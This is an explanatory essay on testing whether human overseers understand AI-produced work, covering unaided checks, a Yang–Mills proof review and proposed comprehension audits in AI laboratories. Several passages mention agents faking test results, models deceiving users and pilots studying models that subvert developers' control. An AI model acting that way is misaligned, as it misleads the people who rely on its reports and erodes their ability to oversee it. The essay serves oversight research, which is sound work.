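Lin and colleagues propose checks that people complete without AI assistance in three fields. In software engineering, a programmer walks through the code and identifies its invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as a bank balance changing only when there is a matching transaction). She also diagnoses a planted bug, justifies an addition before writing it, and traces the causes of a past failure. In healthcare, a doctor reasons through a case without an automated summary, reviews patient charts that contain planted errors, and lists the possible diagnoses herself. She must also recognise when to refer a case to someone else, even though the evidence is incomplete. In education, students solve unfamiliar problems without step-by-step support, explain their reasoning, and recover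 from errors.

Only some of these checks involve reconstruction. The planted bugs and altered charts belong to the planted-flaw test, and the decision to refer a case tests boundary awareness. The doctor's list of diagnoses comes closest to rebuilding an argument, because she has to come up with the possibilities herself. Lin and colleagues give no scoring rules or pass marks for any of the checks, so a hospital using them would have to supply its own.

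Lin and colleagues insist on independence from the AI because they want to know whether a person can still reason when its help is absent, delayed or contested. If a doctor explains a diagnosis with an AI's assistance, a good explanation may reflect the assistance. The contested case matters most for an overseer, because she is deciding whether to believe the AI and can't settle that by asking it why she should. They do not object to all tools, and they recommend occasional short checks over constant monitoring. If a check shows that someone depends entirely on the AI, they would have the organisation redesign the work, add a second reviewer or move the responsibility to someone who can carry it.

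The evidence that people gradually lose such abilities when they rely on AI is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations without AI in which they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the paper also cites a study of a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. An organisation therefore can't tell whether AI has weakened its overseers until it takes the AI away for an hour and checks how well they work.

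### What it means to understand a proof

Mathematics is the most developed case, partly because researchers have worked out in detail what understanding a proof involves. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues published a model for assessing how well undergraduates understand a proof they have read. Three of its seven facets concern particular statements in the proof, and the other four concern the proof as a whole.

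Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is short enough to illustrate all seven. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only exact divisors are 1 and itself. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number *N*. Dividing *N* by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor, so *N* has a prime factor missing from the list. Therefore, no finite list can contain all the primes.

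| Facet | A question about Euclid's proof |
| --- | --- |
| Meaning of terms and statements (local) | What is a prime, and what does the theorem claim? |
| Logical status of statements and the type of proof (local) | Does the proof assume that the list contains every prime? |
| Justification of claims (local) | Why does no prime on the list divide *N*? |
| Summary of the main ideas | How would you explain the proof in one sentence? |
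| Division into parts | Which part constructs *N*, and which part uses it? |
| Transfer of the method | Can you show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? |
| Illustration with examples | What happens if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13? |

The last question tests for a common mistake, since many people remember the proof as showing that *N* is itself prime. For that list, *N* is 30,031, which is not prime because it equals 59 × 509. A student who can recite the proof but is surprised by this has misunderstood it. The transfer question is harder still. The trick is to multiply all the primes on a list of that kind together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1, which someone who has only memorised Euclid's steps is unlikely to think of.

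Checking a proof line by line is a different skill. A careful reader can confirm that the remainder is always 1 without asking why the proof multiplies the primes and adds 1. Software can do this kind of checking too. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, people generally leave it to programs such as Lean. According to *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026), Lean's core program checks every step against the definitions and assumptions it receives. It neither needs nor produces a summary of the main ideas.

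Conversely, a mathematician can have the right idea and get a sign wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three of the papers without code because of a sign error, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts.

People want more from a proof than correctness. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* points out that proofs also turn patterns into general principles and expose the conditions on which a conclusion depends. An overseer needs to know those conditions too. The director has to know that the case for the alert depends on the patients being equally ill, and she would not learn that from a certificate that the report contains no errors.

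### The Yang–Mills proof

In autumn 2026, five leading experts had to assess a proof that a computer had checked but that they did not fully understand. An OpenAI model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists have used the theory for decades as part of the Standard Model, their account of elementary particles, without a proof that a consistent construction of it exists.

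Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, explains that the proof divides space and time into a lattice of tiny cells, describes the fields on the lattice and then shrinks the cells towards zero. Earlier attempts had run into trouble at the shrinking stage. The new proof completes this stage for the pure theory, which leaves out particles of matter. It does not settle the other half of the million-dollar problem, the question of whether exciting the field always takes at least some minimum amount of energy (the "mass gap").

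OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls manuscripts of this kind raw research data. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand its new results. The physicist and Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the five-person committee for Yang–Mills.

The committee started with the wording of the theorem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the version written for people. In a statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained why. A computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one that OpenAI announced.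 At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

In the framework of Mejía-Ramos and colleagues, this work concerned the meaning of terms and statements. It took great expertise and revealed a problem Lean could not have detected. But the experts could do it without knowing why the construction works, much as someone could confirm that Euclid's theorem is about primes without following his proof.

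According to Antipov, who cites *Scientific American*, the proof was so long and complicated that the experts used OpenAI's Astra model to study the code. They acknowledged that their understanding was still incomplete. The committee plans meetings to help people understand the result, first for an extended group of experts and eventually for the wider community.

Using Astra was sensible, and it may have been the only way to get through the code in a few weeks. But it makes it harder to tell how much of the argument the experts could now explain on their own. In an unaided test, one of them would explain at a blackboard how the proof keeps the theory under control as the cells shrink, where the earlier attempts went wrong, and what has to change if the theory includes quarks. OpenAI has also announced a result on the theory with quarks, so an examiner could compare that answer with it. The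 committee's two statements describe no such test, and it would be unfair to expect one so soon.

The experts could accept the theorem without being able to rebuild the proof because they had a separate and very strong reason to think each step was valid. The medical director seldom has such a reason, because no program can certify from the report alone that two groups of patients were equally ill.

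### Experiments that take the AI away

Several experiments let people work with an AI and then test them without it. In Sankaranarayanan's repair task, for example, programmers had to fix their own code without AI. The experiments below used quizzes, puzzles or exams, and none asked people to rebuild an AI's whole argument. Some tests covered a particular piece of work, and others covered a general skill.

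Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested how well fifteen graduate students understood an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines. The students had 30 minutes to add each feature, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. After each feature they took a ten-minute quiz on the application. Some questions asked how its behaviour would change if someone removed a block of code, and one asked them to explain how three functions worked together.

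The students averaged 7.27 out of 15 on the quiz after using Copilot and 7.86 after working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 15 students, the study can't rule out that Copilot somewhat helped or harmed understanding. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 on the quiz. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the time they used Copilot. This should have raised their later scores, but they may also have been more tired.

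While using Copilot, the half of the students who showed more understanding on the quiz switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as the others. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring half. Inspecting code may build understanding, but students who already understand code may be more inclined to inspect it.

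White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, also tested understanding of particular pieces of code. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs, three of them with help from Google's Gemini. After each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions without the AI. Scores were close to the maximum for both sets of programs, so the quiz was unlikely to detect a benefit from the AI. The code stayed on the screen during the questions, so the quiz tested reading more than reconstruction. The researchers had written the programs, so the AI was explaining code it had not written.

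Their clearest finding was about effort. The students wore a device that buzzed every few seconds, and they pressed a button each time. They responded 11.2% more slowly when reading with AI than without it, and were still 6.9% slower during the quiz afterward, when they no longer had the AI. Yet they did not rate the work as more demanding. An overseer may be as poor a judge of how hard she has worked on a report as of how well she understands it.

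Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured something more general: how well 52 developers, some of them using AI, learned an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Fan's summary, those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster at the task. Yao adds that developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more skilled or keener to begin with. Because the quiz was about the library, a developer could do well on it and remember little of the program she had just finished, or understand that program and fail questions about parts of the library it didn't use.

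Access to AI can also raise later unaided scores. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of this modest gain remained a week later. The gain was mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had access.

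*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examined whether assisted work predicts unassisted work. Wu and colleagues gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. In the middle phase, some participants could give up a few points to learn where an object belonged. Predictions based on scores from that phase overestimated how well people who had used the help would do in the final phase, which had no AI, and underestimated the people who hadn't used it. The randomised comparison gave weaker evidence. People offered help for a few points improved less than people offered none, but the difference was small enough that it may have been chance.

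| Experiment | What the unaided test covered | Particular work or general skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qiao and colleagues | The application that participants had just modified | Particular |
| White and colleagues | Short programs that participants had just read | Particular |
| Shen and Tamkin | A programming library | General, within one library |
| Wu and colleagues | New puzzles of the same kind | General |

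The director needs to understand a particular report, so the studies by Qiao and colleagues and by White and colleagues are the most relevant, but both are small and neither found a clear effect. The stronger results concern general skill, which also matters to a hospital because a director who never analyses data herself may eventually lose the ability to rebuild any argument of this kind, however carefully she reads the latest one.

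### Passing from memory or from the answer

The obvious way to pass without understanding is to memorise the argument. The director could learn "compare all the patients before and after, check how ill they were, work out the death rates, mention other changes", then carry out each step mechanically.

The examiner can catch this by changing the records without telling her. In the altered spreadsheet, the totals are still 400 and 325 deaths, but the later patients were less ill on arrival.

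| Condition on arrival | Deaths before the alert | Deaths after the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately ill | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) | 152 of 3,800 (4.0%) |
| Severely ill | 280 of 2,000 (14.0%) | 173 of 1,200 (14.4%) |
| All patients | 400 of 5,000 (8.0%) | 325 of 5,000 (6.5%) |

Now there is no improvement among either the moderately or the severely ill. Fewer patients died only because fewer arrived severely ill. A director who follows the recipe without thinking will probably get 8.0% and 6.5%, recognise the figures and recommend keeping the alert. This test is harder than a prediction test on the same point because she has to find out for herself that the later patients were less ill. In a prediction test, the examiner would tell her.

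Knowing the answer in advance can also lead the director to work backwards from it. If she remembers that the AI recommended keeping the alert, she may begin with the patients for whom it fired, see that they died more often, and drop that comparison because it gives the "wrong" result. She may then try others until one favours the alert. Her final argument may still be flawless, so the examiner should have her keep all her working and ask why she rejected each comparison. She should be able to point to a flaw in the comparison itself, such as that the patients for whom the alert fired were sicker to begin with.

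An experienced statistician might be able to rebuild the argument without having read the report, so after the test the examiner can give her the report and ask where its argument differs from hers. For instance, the AI may have left out a group of patients that she included. This takes ten minutes and may also expose a mistake in the report.

### Failing for want of notes or time

Competent people look things up. A doctor who has treated sepsis for twenty years may still check a threshold before relying on it, and an analyst may not remember the formula for a significance test she runs every month. If the examiner takes away everything, including reference materials, both could fail for reasons that have little to do with how well they understand the argument.

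Letting the director bring notes solves this but makes copying a problem again, especially if an AI wrote the notes. As a compromise, she could read the report in a supervised room, without AI, and write a single page of notes by hand to use in the test. A page has room for definitions and figures, but it could also hold a short summary of the argument, so the examiner should still use altered records.

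Some arguments are too long for anyone to rebuild. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* notes that a mathematical argument may span hundreds of papers and several fields, with details that only a few experts in the world can follow. Many capable people couldn't reproduce such an argument in an afternoon, so the examiner can instead ask the overseer for the outline, then pick one or two parts at random for her to rebuild in full. Random choice makes it risky to prepare only the easy parts. If she has learned three of the argument's ten parts, she has a 30% chance of knowing one part picked at random, but only about a 7% chance of knowing both if two are picked.

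### Taking some steps on trust

Even a complete reconstruction leaves some things unexamined. A mathematician who gives Euclid's proof usually takes for granted that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The director assumes that the hospital recorded the deaths correctly. If an overseer may take some steps on trust, the examiner has to decide which ones.

Trusting the fact about prime factors does little harm, because the mathematician can state it exactly and knows that the proof would fail without it. If she instead takes it on trust that the list is missing a prime, she has accepted the conclusion without following the argument.

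So an outline is probably enough if the overseer can supply the central idea herself. For each step she takes on trust, she should also know what happens to the verdict if that step is false, and have some reason to believe it besides the AI's word. The Yang–Mills committee had such a reason, because a computer had checked that the steps were valid. The committee concentrated on whether the theorem was the right one, which the computer could not check. The director could similarly rely on the hospital's analysts for how ill the patients were, provided the analysts worked it out from the records. If they copied it from the AI's report, she is still relying on the AI.

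The number of trusted steps also matters. If an argument needs ten of them, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all ten are right about 90% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to about 60%. If the director then has the analysts confirm five of the ten beyond doubt, the chance that all ten are right rises to about 77%.

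## Examining the people responsible in AI laboratories

A hospital can test one medical director about one report, but an AI laboratory may have hundreds of people approving work done by AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan yet for testing understanding in an AI laboratory. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors orally examine the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research. If those people can't explain the research, the laboratory has to stop developing it and pause any release that depends on it.

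### Less comment on each line of code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. This means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. The person can do this without understanding the output. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote of his own work, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

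Researchers have long expected AI to produce work that is too difficult for people to check. Bodkin and colleagues think a laboratory will lose track of its work much sooner, because there will be too much of it to read. Someone who hasn't read the code may not notice that an agent faked a test result or misunderstood the request. If the fault affects a model's training, the laboratory may have to retrain the model.

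Bodkin and colleagues studied public GitHub code from 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests, proposed changes that others can review and comment on before the project adopts them. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024.

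The first row of the table shows their main result. The other two rows follow from the monthly totals they published.

| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 (46% of the early rate) | 1.44 (36%) |
| Average lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

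The fall in comments per line looks dramatic partly because changes have become longer. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and AI-assisted changes received as many comments as other changes. A reviewer who makes fewer comments on a much longer change is probably reading each line less closely. But the line counts include software-generated files, which people don't normally comment on.

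Among changes without detected AI, the share that anyone reviewed barely moved, from 78% in early 2024 to 79% in June 2026. It was 71% for AI-assisted changes. The share fell most among accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter, from 49% to 20%. It fell only to 44% when counting just the projects that were active throughout.

These figures are at best a proxy for understanding. A reviewer may understand a change fully and leave no comments, or leave several that only concern spelling. Comments also reveal little about whether the person who submitted the code understands it. AI tools may correct small faults before a person sees them, which would reduce comments without reducing understanding. Public projects may also differ from the laboratories' private work. Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures only to help choose what to audit, and warn that healthy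 figures don't prove good comprehension either.

### From selection to the meeting

The auditors are technical experts who work with the laboratory for months and can see its code, documents and plans. They audit "contributions", pieces of work that change the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment or a new way of training a model. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed a contribution and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, even if AI did nearly all the work.

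Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or look risky, for instance when a team's output has tripled while comments per line have fallen. Without telling the team, they read the code, the results and any records of decisions, and write a list of questions. If the evidence of understanding is already good or the risk is low, they can write a "screening report" and skip the meeting. They can't use a screening report to fail anyone or to skip the meeting for a contribution they picked at random.

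The team then gets notice of a meeting. The notice should be too short for the team to learn what it ought to have known already, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days. If the team misses the deadline for the meeting, its contribution goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they accepted the results. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must understand the work well enough to question the team themselves.

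Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the value of follow-up questions with an invented case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built software that trains a model with many settings, scores the results and sends the best version to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. When asked what happens to a training run that stops early, the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. An auditor asks to see where it does this, and a colleague discovers that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have won, nobody in the room knows whether one has, and the team fails the examination.

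The question about the unfinished run is a small prediction test. General requests to explain the software would not have exposed the mistake, since the leader had already answered several of them correctly.

### Required depth, grades and appeals

The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different aspects of the work.

| Required depth | Aspects of the contribution |
| --- | --- |
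| Deep understanding | Its architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it |
| Familiarity | The key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model, and the root causes of its behaviour |

The bottom tier exists because nobody fully understands how large AI models work, and it would be unreasonable to fail a team for that. The tier also limits what a pass can show, because a team could explain every step of its training method and pass the audit without knowing why the resulting model deceives its users.

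The team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. To pass, it needs at least one person who can adequately answer each question about the aspects that require deep understanding, and one who has given due thought to each question about the findings and their analysis. The team passes conditionally if it has a gap in a less important area, or has lost the knowledge of someone who left, and it must then fix the problem by a deadline. The team fails if it lacks understanding of something important. As in the framework of Lin and colleagues, strength in other areas doesn't compensate for such a gap.

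A second invented case shows that these grades can be hard to apply. An engineer reran a benchmark because one score was off by six points. The second run looked normal, so the engineer reported it and told the auditors that the published numbers did not depend on what had gone wrong the first time. When they asked what justified leaving out the first run, the engineer couldn't say. Bodkin and colleagues give this a pass with recommendations, reasoning that the engineer made an error of scientific judgment but understood the work.

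The distinction is reasonable, since teams would hide their mistakes if every mistake counted as a failure of understanding. But I doubt auditors would agree about this case. The engineer relied on the second run without seeing that it was a poor reason to ignore the first. On Hills's account, someone who doesn't grasp how a reason bears on a conclusion doesn't understand that conclusion. Under the rubric, teams also fail if they give "meaningfully incorrect" answers about their analysis, and a strict auditor could apply that standard here.

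After the meeting, the team can request corrections to the draft report and then appeal to an audit review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

A failure stops development of the contribution and pauses the release of every system that depends on it until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. The pause also covers use inside the laboratory, since laboratories use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory has to withdraw the affected releases. The individuals should suffer no penalty, and the result must not count against them in performance reviews.

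### Understanding shared by a team

The audit requires understanding from the team as a whole because large research projects divide the work. One person may know the training data and another the software that runs the experiments, so neither could reasonably answer for both.

The audit is easier for large teams because any member can answer a question. Suppose each member can answer a random half of the auditors' questions. A team of four could then answer about 94% of them. Yet all four might miss a fault that arises only when the data and the software interact. The auditors therefore need to ask how the parts work together, which the rubric includes under architecture. They can also disregard anyone who had no role in the work, so a team can't bring in an outside expert to answer for it.

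A team can also lose its understanding when someone leaves. Anyone who keeps building on a departed colleague's work has to learn it within a set period. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

Under the same rule, a hospital's medical director would pass if her statistician understood the sepsis report. That seems acceptable if the two decide together, but if the director can sign without consulting the statistician, the hospital should test her alone.

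### How many audits a laboratory needs

No laboratory could audit everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would probably reveal a widespread loss of understanding. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. The chance that one random contribution passes is 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the laboratory wants a probability *p* of finding at least one failure, the chance that all of them pass must be no more than 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms gives

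*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*),

rounded up to a whole number. With *f* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, this is −4.605 / −0.288, or just over 16, so the laboratory needs 17 audits.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A big laboratory can manage 17 audits a quarter but may not be able to manage 90, so Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to look for warning signs when failures are rarer.

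The calculation assumes that the auditors choose at random and that one contribution's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If most of the 17 contributions come from the same two teams, the auditors learn much less about the rest of the laboratory.

The formula also assumes that an audit always detects missing understanding. If auditors detect it only half the time, *f* must be halved, and the laboratory needs 35 audits instead of 17, or 182 instead of 90. Detection could easily be this unreliable, because ninety minutes is enough for only a sample of questions about a large project.

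Auditors can also wrongly fail teams that do understand their work. If this happens to 5% of such teams, a laboratory where everyone understands still has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. A single failure is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but weak evidence of a general decline. Even with perfect auditors, 17 passes in a row would be consistent with as many as 16% of teams not understanding their work.

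### What university oral exams suggest

Bodkin and colleagues cite the licensing of nuclear reactor operators as a precedent for certifying people's knowledge. But the principles behind reactors are well understood, so the operators' examiners can be surer of the right answers than anyone questioning a team about a new AI training method. Universities are a closer comparison, because many have revived oral exams to check whether students understand work that an AI may have done for them.

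*You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes a biomedical engineering course at Cornell University where 70 students submit written problem sets and then defend them in 20-minute conversations. The instructors no longer grade the written work. At New York University, an AI with a cloned voice questions students about their group projects, partly to find out who relied on their teammates. A comprehension audit deliberately doesn't check whether someone relied on teammates.

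Oral examiners can be very inconsistent. Brownlie (2026), in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, cites research on Norwegian secondary schools in which discussions with the examiners lasted from seven to 23 minutes. In a follow-up study, the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. Comprehension audits could have the same problem, since auditors may leave their agenda to pursue a doubtful answer. If each question has a 2% chance of exposing a critical gap, a team that answers ten questions has an 18% chance of failing and a team that answers 50 has a 64% chance. Brownlie recommends agreed prompts for follow-up questions and a second examiner who checks a sample of the marks.

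Two examiners might also disagree about the same answers, and differences in their questioning don't show how often. Bodkin and colleagues would measure this in a pilot by having two auditors grade each topic separately, with a target of 90% agreement. The target is less demanding than it sounds, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90% of the time. The rate of agreement on topics where at least one auditor found a problem would be more informative.

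There is little evidence on cheating. A researcher who video-recorded oral exams in Norway wrote in The Conversation that the study found no students passing off other people's work as their own. But the recordings predate ChatGPT, and viewers won't spot a well-rehearsed answer on video. Brownlie warns that students can use AI to rehearse convincing answers, and that a student who wrote every word may freeze under pressure. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to make allowances for anxiety, disability and language, and to check their own understanding by repeating answers back.

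### Cramming, blame and cost

A team that doesn't understand its work may try to learn it between receiving notice of an audit and meeting the auditors. Short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions make this harder. If the team succeeds anyway, the laboratory now has people who understand the work, but the auditors are supposed to grade only what the team understood when it approved the work. That is hard to establish from a conversation. Notes and decision records from that time are better evidence, if people wrote them rather than an AI.

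The rule on AI use in the meeting has a similar weakness. Contributors may ask an AI to find things, but the search itself can answer the question. If the team with the ranking software had asked an AI to show where the software excluded unfinished runs, the AI would probably have replied that it doesn't exclude them. The leader exposed the gap by answering before anyone looked. Auditors could require an answer first and allow the search afterwards.

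Auditors may also be too lenient. An outside organisation that depends on a laboratory for income, or for access to its models, has a reason not to report that the staff don't understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor. They concede that few organisations are qualified at present and that these rely on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation.

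Audits could also turn researchers into scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that researchers are supposed to control what they build, that responsibility is shared and that the laboratory must not punish anyone. This helps, but a team whose gap holds up a major release will be unpopular whatever its performance reviews contain. The rule would work better if managers who set impossible workloads also had to answer for the failure.

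The audits appear to require only a modest amount of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or roughly 52 hours per audit, excluding training and setting up access. According to Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, universities adopted written exams in the 19th century because oral ones could not cope with growing numbers of students. Sampling avoids much of that problem. For a laboratory racing its competitors, the greater burden is probably the delay when a team fails, which the estimate leaves out, but the prospect of that delay also gives the laboratory a reason to take the audit seriously.

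### Whether people need to understand at all

Some people would reject these tests because they expect AI to review AI's work better than people can. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) asks why people should stay involved in the details if coding agents keep getting smarter. He thinks people should still understand the code, but that those who agree with him often give a slightly wrong reason, which is that they need to check whether the agent's work is correct.

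Bodkin and colleagues base their argument largely on the need for checking. They argue that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate for safety, and that even researchers who want to automate AI research acknowledge that making it safe is an unsolved problem. They would keep people in charge until a laboratory can make a strong case that doing otherwise is safe. They also cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand what they approve.

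The strength of this reply depends on the kind of work. The Yang–Mills committee could rely on Lean to check a proof, but no comparable tool can check whether a new training method will make a model deceptive. An AI reviewer can help, but a model reviewing its own code may miss the same kinds of mistakes it made when writing it.

A person who understands the work may still miss the faults that the AI misses. If AI reviewers find 99% of serious faults and people who pass an audit find almost none of the rest, the audits add little to checking. A laboratory could test this by planting faults that its AI reviewers miss and seeing whether teams that passed their audits find more of them than teams that failed. Bodkin and colleagues don't propose this experiment, which would be the most useful addition to their plan.

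Human understanding matters for making decisions as well as for checking. When an AI reviewer reports a problem, a person may have to decide whether to stop a costly training run, and will be poorly placed to do so if their only account of the problem comes from another AI. This reason for wanting human understanding would weaken if laboratories let AI systems make those decisions too, but better review software can't settle who should be in charge.

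### Outside assessors without comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of their method. The laboratories have since begun to give outsiders access, but to examine other things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessors used staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They were assessing the speed of the research, which employees can describe without understanding the code.

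On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, covering the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. None of these plans includes testing what the staff understand.

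The terms of access would also make a comprehension audit difficult. The second of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) would give auditors months of deep access and the authority to interview staff, which Bodkin and colleagues consider sufficient. OpenAI's pilots offer less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others.

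Limits on publication are a further obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees' statements are the main evidence in a comprehension audit, so under these terms a laboratory could keep a failure out of a public report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI has declined.

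The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would last about three months and would not require the laboratory to pause anything. It could show whether auditors agree with each other and whether they can prepare in the time available. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if nearly every team passed, the pilot could not show whether the teams understood their work or the audit was too easy. The auditors could also estimate the false-pass rate by giving some people a day to study a contribution they had no part in, with an AI's help, and then examining them on it.
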